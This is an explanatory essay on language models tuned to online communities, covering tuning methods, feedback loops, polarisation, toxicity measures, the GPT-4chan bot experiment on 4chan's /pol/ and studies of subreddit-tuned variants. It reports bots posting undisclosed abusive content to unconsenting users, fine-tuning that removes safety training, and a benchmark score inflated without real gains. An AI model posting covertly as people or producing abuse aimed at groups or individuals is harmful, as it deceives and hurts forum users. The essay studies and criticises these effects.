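# Language models tuned by online communities: polarisation, extremist content, insults and doxxing

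## How a community tunes a writing tool, and how harm could follow

Community tuning means adapting a shared language model to one online community using that community's posts, votes or ratings. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. The shared model is called the base model, and each tuned copy is a variant. Tuning has become easy because developers including Google, Meta and Microsoft publish the weights of some of their models. Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine what a model writes. Anyone who downloads them can continue training the model.

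Many people who want a writing tool tuned to their community have harmless reasons. Guo, Schnitzler and Gero (2026), in *Seed Bank, Co-op, Stoop Swap*, ran four workshops in which over a hundred creative writers imagined a model run by and for writers. The participants tended to prefer small models they could run on their own machines, and they cared a good deal about consent to the use of their work. Guo and colleagues reserve the term "community models" for models that members help to design and create. Community tuning doesn't require members' involvement, since an administrator can tune a model on a forum's archive without asking them.

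Suppose a city has two forums about its roads, one for cyclists and one for drivers. Each forum takes the same writing assistant and trains its own copy on its archive. Members then ask the tool for replies and publish them, sometimes after editing them. After half a year, the archives contain many posts that the tool wrote, and both forums train their copies again. By then, the two copies may have drifted apart, one or both may be nastier than their forum was at the start, and their replies may keep naming the same councillor. The training and posting have a real precedent in GPT-4chan, a bot whose maker trained it on an abusive message board and then let it post there.

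### Three ways to tune

The simplest method is fine-tuning on posts, which continues the model's original training on a smaller set of text. At each point in a post, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training adjusts the weights to make the word the member wrote more probable. Over thousands of posts, the tuned model picks up the forum's vocabulary, subjects and tone, roughly in the proportions in which they occur. Unless someone filters the archive first, a post that everyone hated counts as much as one that everyone loved. Deleting a post from the forum after training does not remove its influence, which stays in the weights until someone trains the model again or goes back to the base model.

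Altering every weight takes a lot of computing power, so most hobbyists use low-rank adapters instead. These leave the original weights unchanged, train two thin matrices for each large one, and add their product to it as a correction. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, and a rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072, under 1% as many. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) tuned six small models this way on 15,000 records of instructions and answers, using one graphics processor on Google Colab, which runs users' code on Google's machines.

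Their result makes it harder to blame a forum for its variant's behaviour. The 15,000 records contained no intentionally toxic text, yet in five of the six models the share of replies that a classifier rated as toxic rose by at least 2.5 percentage points. For one version of Google's Gemma it rose from 1.1% to 8.8%, on a set that included many deliberately provocative prompts. A variant can therefore become more abusive without being trained on abusive text, because further training removes some of the restraint that the developer had added. A fair test of the effect of a forum's posts would compare its variant with a copy tuned on bland text as well as with the original model. Toxicity was also hard to predict in variants that hobbyists had uploaded to the sharing site Hugging Face. An "uncensored" Llama 2 gave toxic replies to 10% of the prompts, while a Gemma 2 variant with a similar purpose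 did so for 0.8%.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that fine-tuning trains a model towards a chosen answer, whereas preference training uses judgements about which of several candidate answers is better. Direct preference optimisation, a common version, widens the gap in probability between the preferred answer and the other one, measured against a frozen copy of the earlier model. A setting in the formula limits how far the variant strays from that copy. This change is also stored in the weights and lasts until someone replaces them.

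A forum doesn't need to ask its members to rank replies, because their votes already show which ones they prefer. In *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) collected over a million pairs of replies from 187 subreddits, the separate forums that make up Reddit. Both replies in a pair answered the same question, and one counted as preferred if it was posted later and still got at least twice as many upvotes. The timing matters because early replies collect votes merely by being visible for longer. Kumar and colleagues illustrate why the community matters with r/askliberal and r/Conservative, whose members would vote very differently on the same two comments. But knowing the subreddit helped prediction only slightly. In political subreddits, a scoring model correctly guessed which reply had won the vote 64.2% of the time when given the subreddit's name and 63.4% without it. Either voters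 on all sides reward much the same things, or the question itself usually reveals which forum it came from.

Conditioning on posts means putting some of the community's posts in the model's input along with the request, so that the model imitates them. This doesn't change the model's weights, and the effect lasts only as long as the posts stay in the input. If the software fetches recent posts for every request, the effect can last indefinitely, and the tool would follow a change in the forum's mood within minutes.

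Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, tried all three methods on the same communities, including support groups for people with eating disorders. They had no explicit rankings, so they inferred them by scoring a candidate reply higher the closer it lay, in a numerical map of meaning, to replies that the community had accepted in similar threads. On the eating-disorder forums, language models acting as judges preferred the preference-trained model to the fine-tuned one in 57.6% of comparisons, to the model with example posts in its input in 64.1%, and to the untouched model in 72.2%. The researchers had checked these judges against experts on 200 examples. The model they tested was small and fairly old, and a current model might make much better use of example posts. Gerard and Volkova warn that their method reproduces a community's harmful norms along with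 the rest, and that organised voters could steer it.

### The loop in four links

For the two road forums to go wrong in the way described, four things have to happen, and each can fail on its own.

1. Posts shape the variant. Training on the forum's text or votes has to change what the copy writes, beyond what any further training would do.
2. The variant shapes posts. Members have to publish its drafts without editing them back into what they would have written anyway.
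3. Posts shape readers' opinions. People who read the forum have to think differently afterwards.
4. Readers supply the next training data. Their new posts and votes have to go back into the model, through its weights or its input.

Each link in the loop needs its own evidence. A forum that tunes its tool only once has no loop, no matter how unpleasant the tool is. If a shift in tone is halved at each of four links, it returns at a sixteenth of its original size and eventually dies out. The loop can amplify a shift only if at least one link enlarges it.

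### Four outcomes that need separate names

Divergence means that the outputs of two variants grow more different. Extremity is how far an opinion or a text lies from the middle of the scale in use. Polarisation means that groups of people grow further apart in opinion or more hostile to each other, which can happen over posts that no model helped write. Variants can diverge without becoming extreme. For example, the cyclists' copy may come to favour long posts with footnotes and the drivers' copy short jokes. Both copies could also become equally abusive, and so more extreme, without diverging. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, found that copies of one model diverged under partisan feedback even when the simulated audiences grew no more extreme.

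A tuned tool can also contribute to harm against a particular person. An insult is a demeaning remark aimed at someone. Harassment is hostile attention to one person that persists or accumulates, whether it comes from one sender or from many who each post once. If a tool gives forty members one insult each to post about the same person, the result can be harassment even though each member was only rude once. Doxxing, which need not involve rude language, is publishing someone's private or identifying details, such as a home address, without their consent.

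Toxicity scores, the usual measure, miss much of this. A classifier estimates how likely readers are to find a text rude, hateful or threatening, but definitions vary. The one Hawkins and colleagues used is designed to detect abuse of groups on grounds such as religion or sex. A polite post that gives a councillor's address and the time she leaves for work would probably score close to zero.

### Copying and selection

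Say that 60% of the posts on the drivers' forum are hostile. A variant that copies the forum faithfully writes hostile posts 60% of the time, and if the next version trains on those outputs, the share is still 60%, after one round or after twenty. Now let members choose which outputs to keep for the next round, and let them be 1.5 times as likely to keep a hostile one. The new share is

(1.5 × 0.60) / (1.5 × 0.60 + 0.40) = 0.69

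and repeating the step gives 77% and then 84%. This is an illustration with invented numbers. It assumes that every output is simply hostile or not, that the next version trains on nothing but the kept outputs and copies them perfectly, and that the members' taste for hostility stays the same throughout.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved the general result in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They modelled users who pick one of several outputs, with odds that depend on how much they like each, and showed that a model retrained only on the picks ends up producing only what those users like best. When users choose among very many candidates, the procedure is mathematically the same as preference training, with a weaker tie to the original model after each round. So a forum that fine-tunes a model on posts somebody picked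 is in effect doing preference training, even if it believes it is only fine-tuning. The change is slower with fewer candidates. If the drivers choose between two drafts at a time, with the same odds of 1.5 to 1, the three rounds give 65%, 69% and 74%.

Selecting for one trait also selects for other traits that tend to occur with it. In one test on images, Ferbach and colleagues rewarded only a classifier's confidence in its label, with no preference for any subject, yet the mix of subjects became increasingly uneven. If vivid posts on a drivers' forum tend to be hostile, drivers who vote for vivid posts could raise the share of hostile ones without wanting to.

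Outside data limits this process. If the original posts, still 60% hostile, make up half of each round's training text, the hostile share in the illustration rises to about 68% and stops there. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) covers the harder case in which users also gradually come to like what the model shows them. Without outside data, an output that starts with a large enough lead comes to dominate, and users' preferences settle on it. When simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes in an image generator's output rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and when they initially preferred cats, the output shifted towards cats instead. In both cases, the output stayed close to an even mix when 90% of each round's data came from a balanced set of real pictures.

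The guarantee that Wei and colleagues prove requires stricter conditions than that experiment. Outside data must make up more than five-sixths of every round even when users barely prefer one output to another, and the requirement rises steeply as users become choosier. Wei and colleagues also represent users as formulas, so their model leaves out users getting bored or leaving. On a real forum, the closest thing to outside data is what members write without the tool. If the tool's posts influence those members, the data meant to keep the model stable will change too.

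Perfect copying is also a doubtful assumption, and here the evidence points partly the other way. In the experiments of *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), models trained on politicians' tweets and then on their own output moved towards more neutral content over the generations. When the human tweets leaned strongly to either side, the lean shrank, but a moderate lean to the left grew and a moderate lean to the right reversed. Preference training distorts in a different way. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) compared training on the same human responses with equal weights and with extra weight on the preferred ones. In all four pairings of model and dataset, the extra weight improved the fit to people's preferences but worsened the coverage of what people actually write. A variant that a forum has tuned by votes is therefore likely to represent the forum poorly, leaving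 out its less popular members.

### Group polarisation

The third link, from posts to opinions, has been studied for much longer. Group polarisation means that people who discuss an issue together tend to end up with a more extreme view in the direction they already leaned. Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni introduced the concept in 1969, in a study of 140 male secondary school students, according to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*. In Brauer et al.'s (1995) summary, the students were French, and discussion strengthened both their liking for de Gaulle and their dislike of Americans. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein later applied the idea to juries, parties and internet discussion groups. His *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999) gives the two usual explanations, social comparison and persuasive arguments. In social comparison, people who want to stand well with the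 group find that the others lean further than they had assumed, and shift to keep their place. The persuasive arguments explanation is that a group that leans one way produces mostly arguments for that side, so its members hear new reasons for what they already believed and few against it.

A tuned writing tool could feed both processes. Members can use it to add arguments to the pool with almost no effort, nearly all of them on the forum's side, and if many members post its drafts, a view can look more common than it is. But polarisation also depends heavily on who is in the group. Sunstein notes that the political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls, in which a diverse group receives material with competing claims on each issue, do not produce systematic polarisation. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes two experiments in which 455 undergraduates discussed issues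 in groups of two opposed camps of similar size. The camps moved towards each other, and this effect was far larger than the ordinary polarisation that also appeared. Polarisation on the drivers' forum would therefore depend a good deal on whether any cyclists still post there.

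## GPT-4chan: a bot trained on a forum and set loose on it

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, published a video about GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on posts from 4chan, a message board where almost everyone posts anonymously. He used an archive of /pol/, 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, which is notorious for racism, misogyny and conspiracy theories. His bots then posted there in the community's own style, so often that users could hardly miss them.

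### From archive to bot

Kilcher started with GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model that the research group EleutherAI had published for anyone to download. The better-known GPT-3 was available only through OpenAI, and a critic in Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) pointed out that its guardrails would have prevented the project.

The training text was also free to download. 4chan deletes threads within about a week of their becoming inactive, so Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020), in *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, had written a program that checked /pol/ every five minutes and saved each inactive thread. Between June 2016 and November 2019 they collected about 3.3 million threads containing 134.5 million posts. They ran the posts through Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, which scored 37% of them above 0.5 for toxicity and 35% above 0.5 for insults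 to a person or group. Software that looks for names found a person, real or imaginary, in 13% of posts.

Kilcher trained GPT-J on this archive for a single pass, keeping the thread structure so that the model could reply to other posts. His model card, reprinted in GPT-3 Demo's *GPT-4chan*, gives the intended use as reproducing text "according to the distribution of its input data". In the previous section's terms, this is copying without selection, because no one voted on the outputs or picked the best ones for another round.

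GPT-4chan's behaviour can also be attributed to the forum more easily than in most cases, because GPT-J had no safety training for further tuning to weaken. Kilcher, posting as ykilcher, announced the model on Reddit in *This is the worst AI ever*, and readers tried it at once. One typed "hi" and got a rant about illegal immigrants. Another asked for the meaning of life and got rather wholesome advice about finding happiness, which a third reader attributed to the underlying GPT-J.

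Kilcher then connected the model to a program that posted on /pol/ automatically. Posts there show the flag of the country the user seems to be writing from, and the bot's posts showed the flag of the Seychelles. According to The Next Web, it soon posted thousands of messages, and users began to wonder who was writing them. Some suspected a bot and others undercover government officials. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, quotes a user who was sure that so many posts had to be the work of a team.

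The bot's habit of posting empty replies gave it away. Real users also post without text, but they normally attach a picture, which the bot could not do. The habit probably came from the training data, an archive in which Papasavva and colleagues had saved no images. In that archive, 2.3% of posts had no text, so a bot that reproduced this rate would make about 350 blank posts in every 15,000.

Kilcher switched the bot off after 48 hours. Most users had not noticed that he was running nine more bots during the second day. By his count, the bots made about 15,000 posts that day, over 10% of the board's traffic. The figure is plausible, since /pol/ averaged 112,300 posts a day in the years that Papasavva and colleagues covered. He then adjusted the bots and ran them for another day, which brought the total to more than 30,000 posts in about 7,000 threads.

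GPT-4chan did not complete the four links of the loop. The forum's posts clearly shaped the model. The second link, in which members choose to publish a tool's drafts, was missing because Kilcher posted the output himself and the members had not asked for it. He also did not retrain the model on what the board wrote in response. If someone later trained a model on a full year of /pol/, Kilcher's 30,000 posts would make up less than 0.1% of the text, assuming the board's earlier rate of posting.

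### Release and removal

Along with the video, Kilcher published the model's weights on Hugging Face and set up a website where anyone could try it. He also released code for running the model on a server, but withheld the code for the bots. The AI researcher Andrey Kurenkov wrote in The Gradient (2022) that Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release. Hugging Face was still building a feature to "gate" models by making people request access, and one of its staff later said that they should probably have asked him to wait.

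Most of the argument over what to do took place on the model's page. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont posting as KCramer, wrote in *Decision to Post* that she could understand training and testing the model, but asked why Kilcher had let it make 30,000 unfiltered posts. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, proposed a system like those medical researchers use for sensitive data, in which applicants describe their project and sign an agreement.

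Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, replied that the posting experiment was "pretty bad and inappropriate" and that the company would probably have tried to talk Kilcher out of it. But after much internal debate, the company had decided to keep the model up. The model card and the video warned about the model's faults, and Hugging Face had disabled the widget for trying it on the page. Delangue also thought the model might help researchers study places like 4chan, whose text is already in the training data of many large models.

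That position lasted about a day. Other users objected that the weights were more dangerous than the widget, because anyone who had them could generate thousands of posts. On 7 June Hugging Face rushed out its gating feature and applied it to GPT-4chan, and soon afterwards it blocked downloads altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and one user had put a copy on the Internet Archive. Hugging Face could not get those copies back, a problem model marketplaces face in general.

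### Why the truthfulness score misleads

Kilcher had also run GPT-4chan through a standard set of tests, and on one of them, TruthfulQA, it scored higher than both GPT-J and GPT-3. In the video he said that training on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably" makes a model more truthful, and Delangue gave the result as one reason for keeping the model available.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* to get models to repeat common false beliefs, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. They tested their first questions on the largest GPT-3 and discarded those it reliably answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more. Larger models generally did worse, because a model that learns the web's text thoroughly also learns its superstitions. On the multiple-choice version, GPT-J, the model Kilcher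 started from, was 12% less truthful than a related model with about a fiftieth as many weights.

No model in that version did significantly better than random guessing, and most did worse. A model could therefore raise its score without learning anything. On a question with one true answer and three false ones, including a popular myth, random guessing is right 25% of the time, while a model that always picks the myth is never right. If further training makes that model's answers more random, its score rises towards 25%. Kurenkov thinks this is most likely what happened, since GPT-4chan also scored below chance. He predicted that training GPT-J on random strings would raise its score even further.

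GPT-4chan also did better when it had to write its own answers, but a model could score quite well on this test by evading the question. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it avoids stating a falsehood, so "No comment" and true but irrelevant remarks both pass. They therefore also measured whether answers were informative. Their best model, a version of GPT-3, was truthful 58% of the time but both truthful and informative only 21% of the time, compared with 94% and 87% for a human participant. The automatic judge was also a problem, because it had been trained on answers from ordinary models, which look little like posts on /pol/.

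Accounts differ on how much of this Kilcher accepted at the time. Mellor reports that he admitted the benchmark's shortcomings might explain the result. The Gradient criticises him for defending the model as "more truthful" on Twitter and only later arguing that he had meant to expose a flawed test. The flaw was real regardless of his intent, and *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) counts exposing it as a legitimate contribution to research.

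A later model makes the claim about truthfulness even harder to defend. frzr-labs built *Yotsuba* by training a newer base model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with seven billion weights, on a cleaned version of the same /pol/ archive. Its score on a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA fell from 56.3 to 48.5. The developers blame exposure to conspiracy theories and satire. That may be part of the cause, but Yotsuba also scored lower on most other tests, falling from 36.3 to 27.8 on one set of mathematics problems. A simpler explanation for both models is that heavy training on forum text damages some of what the base model had learned. GPT-J had learned to repeat myths, so the damage raised its score, whereas Qwen had learned to avoid at least some of them, so its score fell.

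### The dispute over harm

Much of the criticism concerned consent, and that criticism holds whether or not the posts affected anyone. Oakden-Rayner argued that Kilcher had experimented on people, many of them probably teenagers, without telling them, and that no ethics board would have approved it. Kilcher told Vice that he was a YouTuber, not an academic, and called the project "a prank and light-hearted trolling". Vee points out that he worked outside any institution, so no ethics board had authority over the project.

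On 21 June, after Hugging Face had blocked the downloads, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a statement entitled "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan". They called on members of the AI community to condemn "clearly irresponsible practices" such as Kilcher's deployment, and noted that people had linked the board to white-supremacist violence, including the shooting in Buffalo the month before. By 5 July the statement had 360 signatories, among them the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Liang accepted that there are good scientific reasons to train a model on toxic text, but thought this deployment had none.

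Some critics of the deployment also objected to the letter. Dustin Tran, a researcher at Google Brain, opposed unrestricted deployment but said that a condemnation letter against one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour", according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* Vee questions whom the letter was for. Its signatories mostly came from universities and technology companies, but thousands of hobbyists with free tools could repeat the experiment, and they might not see themselves as part of any "AI community". She also asks how far responsibility extends, given that other people had written the posts, archived them and published the base model.

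Roman Ring, a research engineer at DeepMind, wrote that the bots "self-evidently" contributed to 4chan's echo chamber by "amplifying and solidifying their opinions", and that they might have pushed somebody over the edge. Kurenkov agreed that the bots had reinforced the board's culture, though perhaps only slightly. Kilcher answered that his critics had shown "absolutely zero instances of actual harm". He argued that users of /pol/ already expected bots and vile language, and that his bots were among the mildest things there.

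Neither side had measurements. If the bots matched the board, they added posts without much changing its average tone. Ring's claim would then depend on the extra posts causing group polarisation. They could have, but people who already saw around 100,000 such posts a day might not notice another 15,000. Kilcher's claim that the bots were mild is no better supported. Cramer tried the model four times with harmless tweets, got something offensive three times, and guessed that perhaps 20,000 of the 30,000 posts were toxic. If the bots had copied the board faithfully, about 11,000 of their posts would have scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

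Nobody measured whether the bots changed what users of /pol/ believed or how they behaved. The only evidence is anecdotal, such as Mellor's report that users kept accusing each other of being bots after Kilcher had stopped, and Kilcher's own remark that "Seychelles" had become slang on the board. Kilcher kept logs and offered them to researchers. According to The Gradient, he had planned a paper treating the experiment as a kind of Turing test, but dropped the idea. That paper would have shown whether people could spot the bots, but not whether the bots influenced them. To measure influence, he could have had the bots join randomly chosen threads and compared what humans wrote there with what they wrote in other threads. Lasting changes in individuals would have been much harder to detect, because the identifiers on /pol/ connect a user's posts only within one thread.

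Some also worried about what other people might do with the model. Arthur Holland Michel, a writer on AI for the Red Cross, observed that one person had managed 30,000 posts in a few days and asked what a coordinated team could do. Kilcher thought the model unsuitable for campaigns against particular people because it was "quite hard to make GPT-4chan say something targeted". Kurenkov replied that a model already tuned to produce hate speech would still save a harasser work. The clearest abuse of a named person in the affair came from humans. Oakden-Rayner received transphobic and otherwise hateful messages after criticising Kilcher, who condemned the messages.

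### Later models trained on 4chan

Hobbyists have continued to train models on 4chan, with varying aims. In early 2025 a developer who goes by v2ray released two models under almost the same name as Kilcher's. In *GPT4chan Series Release*, v2ray writes that nobody had made a serious attempt since the original, that 4chan has "coherent replies and nice topics", and that it is fun to get instant answers from an imitation of the site without visiting it. Researchers could also use the models to study how people post there. One model has 8 billion weights and is based on Meta's Llama 3.1, and the other has 24 billion and is based on a model from the French company Mistral. The training posts date mostly from 2023 and leave out /pol/, so the models imitate a different set of communities from Kilcher's. v2ray announced them without any test scores and asked users to moderate the output before putting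 it online.

The developers of Yotsuba were stricter. They give access only to researchers, institutions and safety teams whose legitimacy they can verify. They also forbid anyone to show the output to people who have not agreed to see it, so an experiment like Kilcher's would break their terms.

The Assistant_Pepe models of 2026 are meant to be assistants first. Their developer, SicariusSicariiStuff, set out to "maximize helpfulness + shitposting, while reducing positivity" (*Assistant_Pepe_70B*, 2026). Shitposting means posting deliberately silly or provocative messages, and positivity here means the eager agreeableness of ordinary chatbots. A version with 8 billion weights came out in January (Featherless, *Assistant_Pepe_8B*, 2026), followed by versions with 70 billion in March and 32 billion in May. The same developer has published *Underwater Basket Weaving Tapestries*, a set of 1,000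 conversations from 4chan boards that is also meant to reduce positivity, but it is unclear whether the Pepe models were trained on it.

The 70-billion-parameter version ranked first for its size on the UGI (Uncensored General Intelligence) leaderboard, which scores models on their knowledge of sensitive subjects and their willingness to discuss them. It scored 35.25 on the leaderboard's measure of general knowledge and reasoning, against 30.87 for Meta's own assistant version of Llama 3.1 at the same size. Neither number measures how often a model insults people or how extreme its opinions are.

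SicariusSicariiStuff thinks these results support the idea that 4chan data makes models cleverer, and adds that the 70-billion version solved two trick questions that other models had got wrong. One was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. But the 32-billion version was trained on the same data and never got both right, so the data cannot be the whole explanation. Isolating the effect of the 4chan text would take a controlled comparison, which is more common in research on models trained on subreddits and partisan accounts.

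*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) varied the amount of 4chan text used to train small models from scratch. The researchers then steered each model away from toxic language by adjusting its internal activity as it wrote. The steered models became less toxic as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%. Above that share their toxicity rose again, but it stayed below that of a steered model trained only on clean data. Plain instructions to avoid toxicity also worked better on the 10% model than on the clean one. This supports Delangue's view that such text can be useful to researchers. It is less reassuring about community tuning, where training on the forum's posts comes last and nothing restrains what the model has learned from them unless someone adds a further safeguard.

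## Models trained on subreddits and partisan accounts: copies or caricatures?

Nobody measured whether GPT-4chan was milder or nastier than the board it imitated. Other researchers have trained models on partisan Twitter accounts, subreddits and religious forums, and some of them compared the results with the communities' own posts. This comparison matters for the first link of the loop, where a forum trains a variant on its posts. If the variant exaggerates the community's tone instead of copying it faithfully, the tone gets stronger each time the forum retrains, even if no member votes for a nastier draft.

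To judge whether a tuned model copies or caricatures its community, researchers need to compare its output with posts that members wrote themselves on similar subjects, using the same classifier to score both. Comparing it with the base model isn't enough, because a forum is often ruder than the base model, so a tuned model can be far ruder than its base model and still milder than its forum.

### Early models of partisans and forums

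In *CommunityLM* (2022), Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, one on Republicans' tweets and the other on Democrats'. They counted anyone who followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones as a Democrat, and anyone who followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones as a Republican. Each copy got about 4.76 million tweets, none later than 10 April 2020, when a national survey began asking Americans to rate 30 public figures and groups from 0 to 100.

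The researchers had both models complete a phrase such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times for each of the 30 subjects. A classifier labelled the completions negative, neutral or positive. The more favourable model matched the more favourable party 97.33% of the time, or for about 29 of the 30 subjects.

That result shows only that the models got the direction right. If Republicans rate a senator at 40 and Democrats at 50, a Republican model that produces only abuse and a Democratic model that produces only praise would still count as correct. Jiang and colleagues also averaged the sentiment of real tweets mentioning each name, which gave the correct party 93.33% of the time. But they reported only which party was more favourable. Comparing the size of the gap between parties in the real and generated tweets would have shown whether the models exaggerated it.

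The models' completions of "Dr. Fauci is a" look like caricatures of the two parties. The Republican model's most likely next word was "liar" and the Democratic model's was "hero", but in the survey Republicans gave Fauci 58 out of 100, only eight points less than Democrats. However, committed partisans on Twitter are not typical of their parties, so the training tweets may have been as hostile as the Republican model's output. Both models also copied much of their output. After ten passes through the data, 65% of the Republican model's completions and 70% of the Democratic model's already existed in the training tweets.

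In *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, Wald and Pfahler (2023) tuned GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, separately on conversations from six sources: the stock-trading forum WallStreetBets, cryptocurrency subreddits, Reddit's discussions of COVID-19, a subreddit opposed to pandemic measures, a Muslim forum and a Christian forum. Each tuned model answered 266 prompts about groups of people, such as "What do you think about women?", 50 times.

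The variants had quite different biases. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, the variant tuned on the Christian forum averaged 0.316 when asked about Christians and 0.080 when asked about Muslims, a gap almost twice as wide as the base model's. The variant tuned on the Muslim forum had similar averages for the two groups, 0.174 for Christians and 0.143 for Muslims. All six variants had a smaller sentiment gap between rich and poor people than the base model did, so tuning on a forum doesn't make every bias worse.

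Wald and Pfahler compared the variants with GPT-Neo, not with the forums' own posts, so these results don't show whether the variants were faithful. They wanted to use the variants to measure the communities' prejudices, which assumes that the variants are good copies. Two of their observations give some reason to doubt this. Nearly every reply from the WallStreetBets variant contained abuse or was about banning someone from Reddit, which would be a remarkable rate for the forum itself. Models trained for more than two passes also tended to return to the forum's favourite subjects regardless of the prompt, so too much training may be enough to make a model exaggerate the forum's habits.

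### Variants measured against their own communities

The best evidence for faithful copying comes from Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment to Online Communities*. They studied six Twitter communities about dieting and body image, including one that promoted eating disorders and one that opposed them. For each community, they tuned a copy of Meta's Llama 3 on up to 10,000 tweets, mixed with 52,000 general examples so that the model would still follow instructions. They then compared members' tweets with tweets from the tuned copy and from an untuned Llama 3 that had 250 of the community's tweets in its input.

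In most of the communities, the tuned variant's toxicity scores were closer to the members' than the untuned model's were. A specialist who saw 300 pairs of generated tweets picked the variant's as more typical of the community 248 times. The researchers also trained a classifier to guess which community a tweet came from. It was right for 74% of members' tweets, but its F1 score, a related measure of accuracy, was only 0.53 on the variants' tweets and 0.40 on the untuned model's. This suggests that the variants did not exaggerate what was distinctive about their communities, because exaggeration should have made their tweets easier to place than the real ones.

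Some of that difficulty may have arisen because the variants had to write about topics that rarely came up in their training tweets. Chu and colleagues also removed incoherent tweets and near-copies before comparing the variants. Their check for harmful content was small. Two specialists labelled 360 tweets and agreed on a category of harm for only 41.

Churina and Jaidka (2024), in *Incivility and Rigidity*, chose two sources that differ sharply in manners. One was r/ChangeMyView, a closely moderated subreddit where people ask others to argue them out of an opinion. The other was a collection of Twitter replies to members of the US Congress. From posts that human experts had annotated, they used about 1,400 from Reddit and 2,900 from Twitter to tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, on each source separately and on both together. They compared the variants' political arguments with people's,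 and with those of an untuned GPT-3.5 that had a few examples in its input. The Perspective classifier gave these average toxicity scores:

| Source of the posts | People | Untuned model with examples | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.180 | 0.064 | 0.210 |
| Replies to Congress | 0.194 | 0.082 | 0.180 |
| Both | 0.187 | 0.073 | 0.176 |

The fine-tuned models were about as toxic as the people they imitated, and the untuned model was less than half as toxic. This fits poorly with the claim in the paper's abstract that fine-tuning on both platforms "amplifies adversarial tone and toxicity". The variant trained on both platforms was slightly less toxic than the people. Only the Reddit variant was more toxic than its source, and the difference was small. The text gives an effect size of 0.8, but the averages and spreads in the table imply about 0.2. The averages may not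 capture differences in kind, since Churina and Jaidka also report that the Twitter variants did worst on personal attacks and incoherence.

The paper's other main finding is that fine-tuned models argue in a narrower range of ways than people do. The Reddit variant cited outside authorities such as laws and studies 11 times, and the Twitter variant once. The difference between the variants is clear, but the paper's two tables of these counts contradict each other, so it is unclear whether either variant cited authorities less than people did. On a 12-point scale of agreement with other views, the Reddit variant averaged 1.62 and the people 2.08.

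On Perspective's rating of how curious a text seems, however, the untuned model varied least. The standard deviation on r/ChangeMyView was 0.202 for people's posts, 0.178 for the fine-tuned model's and 0.022 for those of the untuned model given examples. Almost every argument that GPT-3.5 wrote without fine-tuning received nearly the same high score. A forum that relied on example posts might get a tool that was more polite but whose posts all sounded alike.

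### Where the extra abuse comes from

A variant that is more toxic than its community may not have learned the extra toxicity from it. Hawkins and colleagues showed that further tuning, even on harmless data, can undo a developer's work to reduce toxicity. Before Google trained Gemma 2 to follow instructions, the model gave toxic replies to 6.6% of the prompts. Google's training cut that to 0.6%, and tuning on the harmless data brought it back to 6.0%. Llama 3.1 went from 7.8% to 4.1% and back to 7.3%. These two models may simply have returned to patterns learned from the web. However, the older Gemma ended at 8.8%, well above the 5.0% it started from, so a return to old patterns can't explain everything.

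Hawkins and colleagues tested 12 model variants from Hugging Face. One of them, a version of Microsoft's Phi-3, gave toxic replies to 10.0% of prompts and another version to 3.9%, compared with 3.5% for the original Phi-3. None of the 12 came with safety test results. They call the variants "community-tuned" because members of the open-model community made them. The variants weren't trained to imitate a particular forum, so there is no source community to compare them with.

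Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, separated the effect of a community's posts more cleanly. Counterspeech means replies that challenge abuse or try to calm it down. They had versions of Llama 2, with 13 billion weights, reply to 128 toxic comments from political subreddits. The untuned model wrote no toxic replies, and a version tuned on 500 examples of hate speech and suitable answers wrote one (0.8%). When they added about 7,500 pairs of comments and replies from five political subreddits to the training data, the model wrote 17 (13.3%).

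The variant's toxicity probably came from the Reddit text, since 19.36% of the training pairs were above the toxicity threshold. By that measure, the variant was less toxic than its training data. But the comparison is rough, because the variant was replying only to toxic comments and was instructed to write counterspeech.

To test whether the model was copying the person it was answering, the researchers added some of that person's earlier comments to the input. Among versions tuned on Reddit, 7.6% of replies were toxic with these comments and 9.9% without them, so the training data was the more likely cause of the toxicity.

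Cima and colleagues therefore advise giving a model context when it is used instead of training it on that context. Their best version was an untuned model that was given the preceding conversation and ten of the abusive commenter's past comments. None of its replies crossed the toxicity threshold. In an experiment, 2,444 raters judged its replies more adequate than the plain model's and more likely to persuade the commenter.

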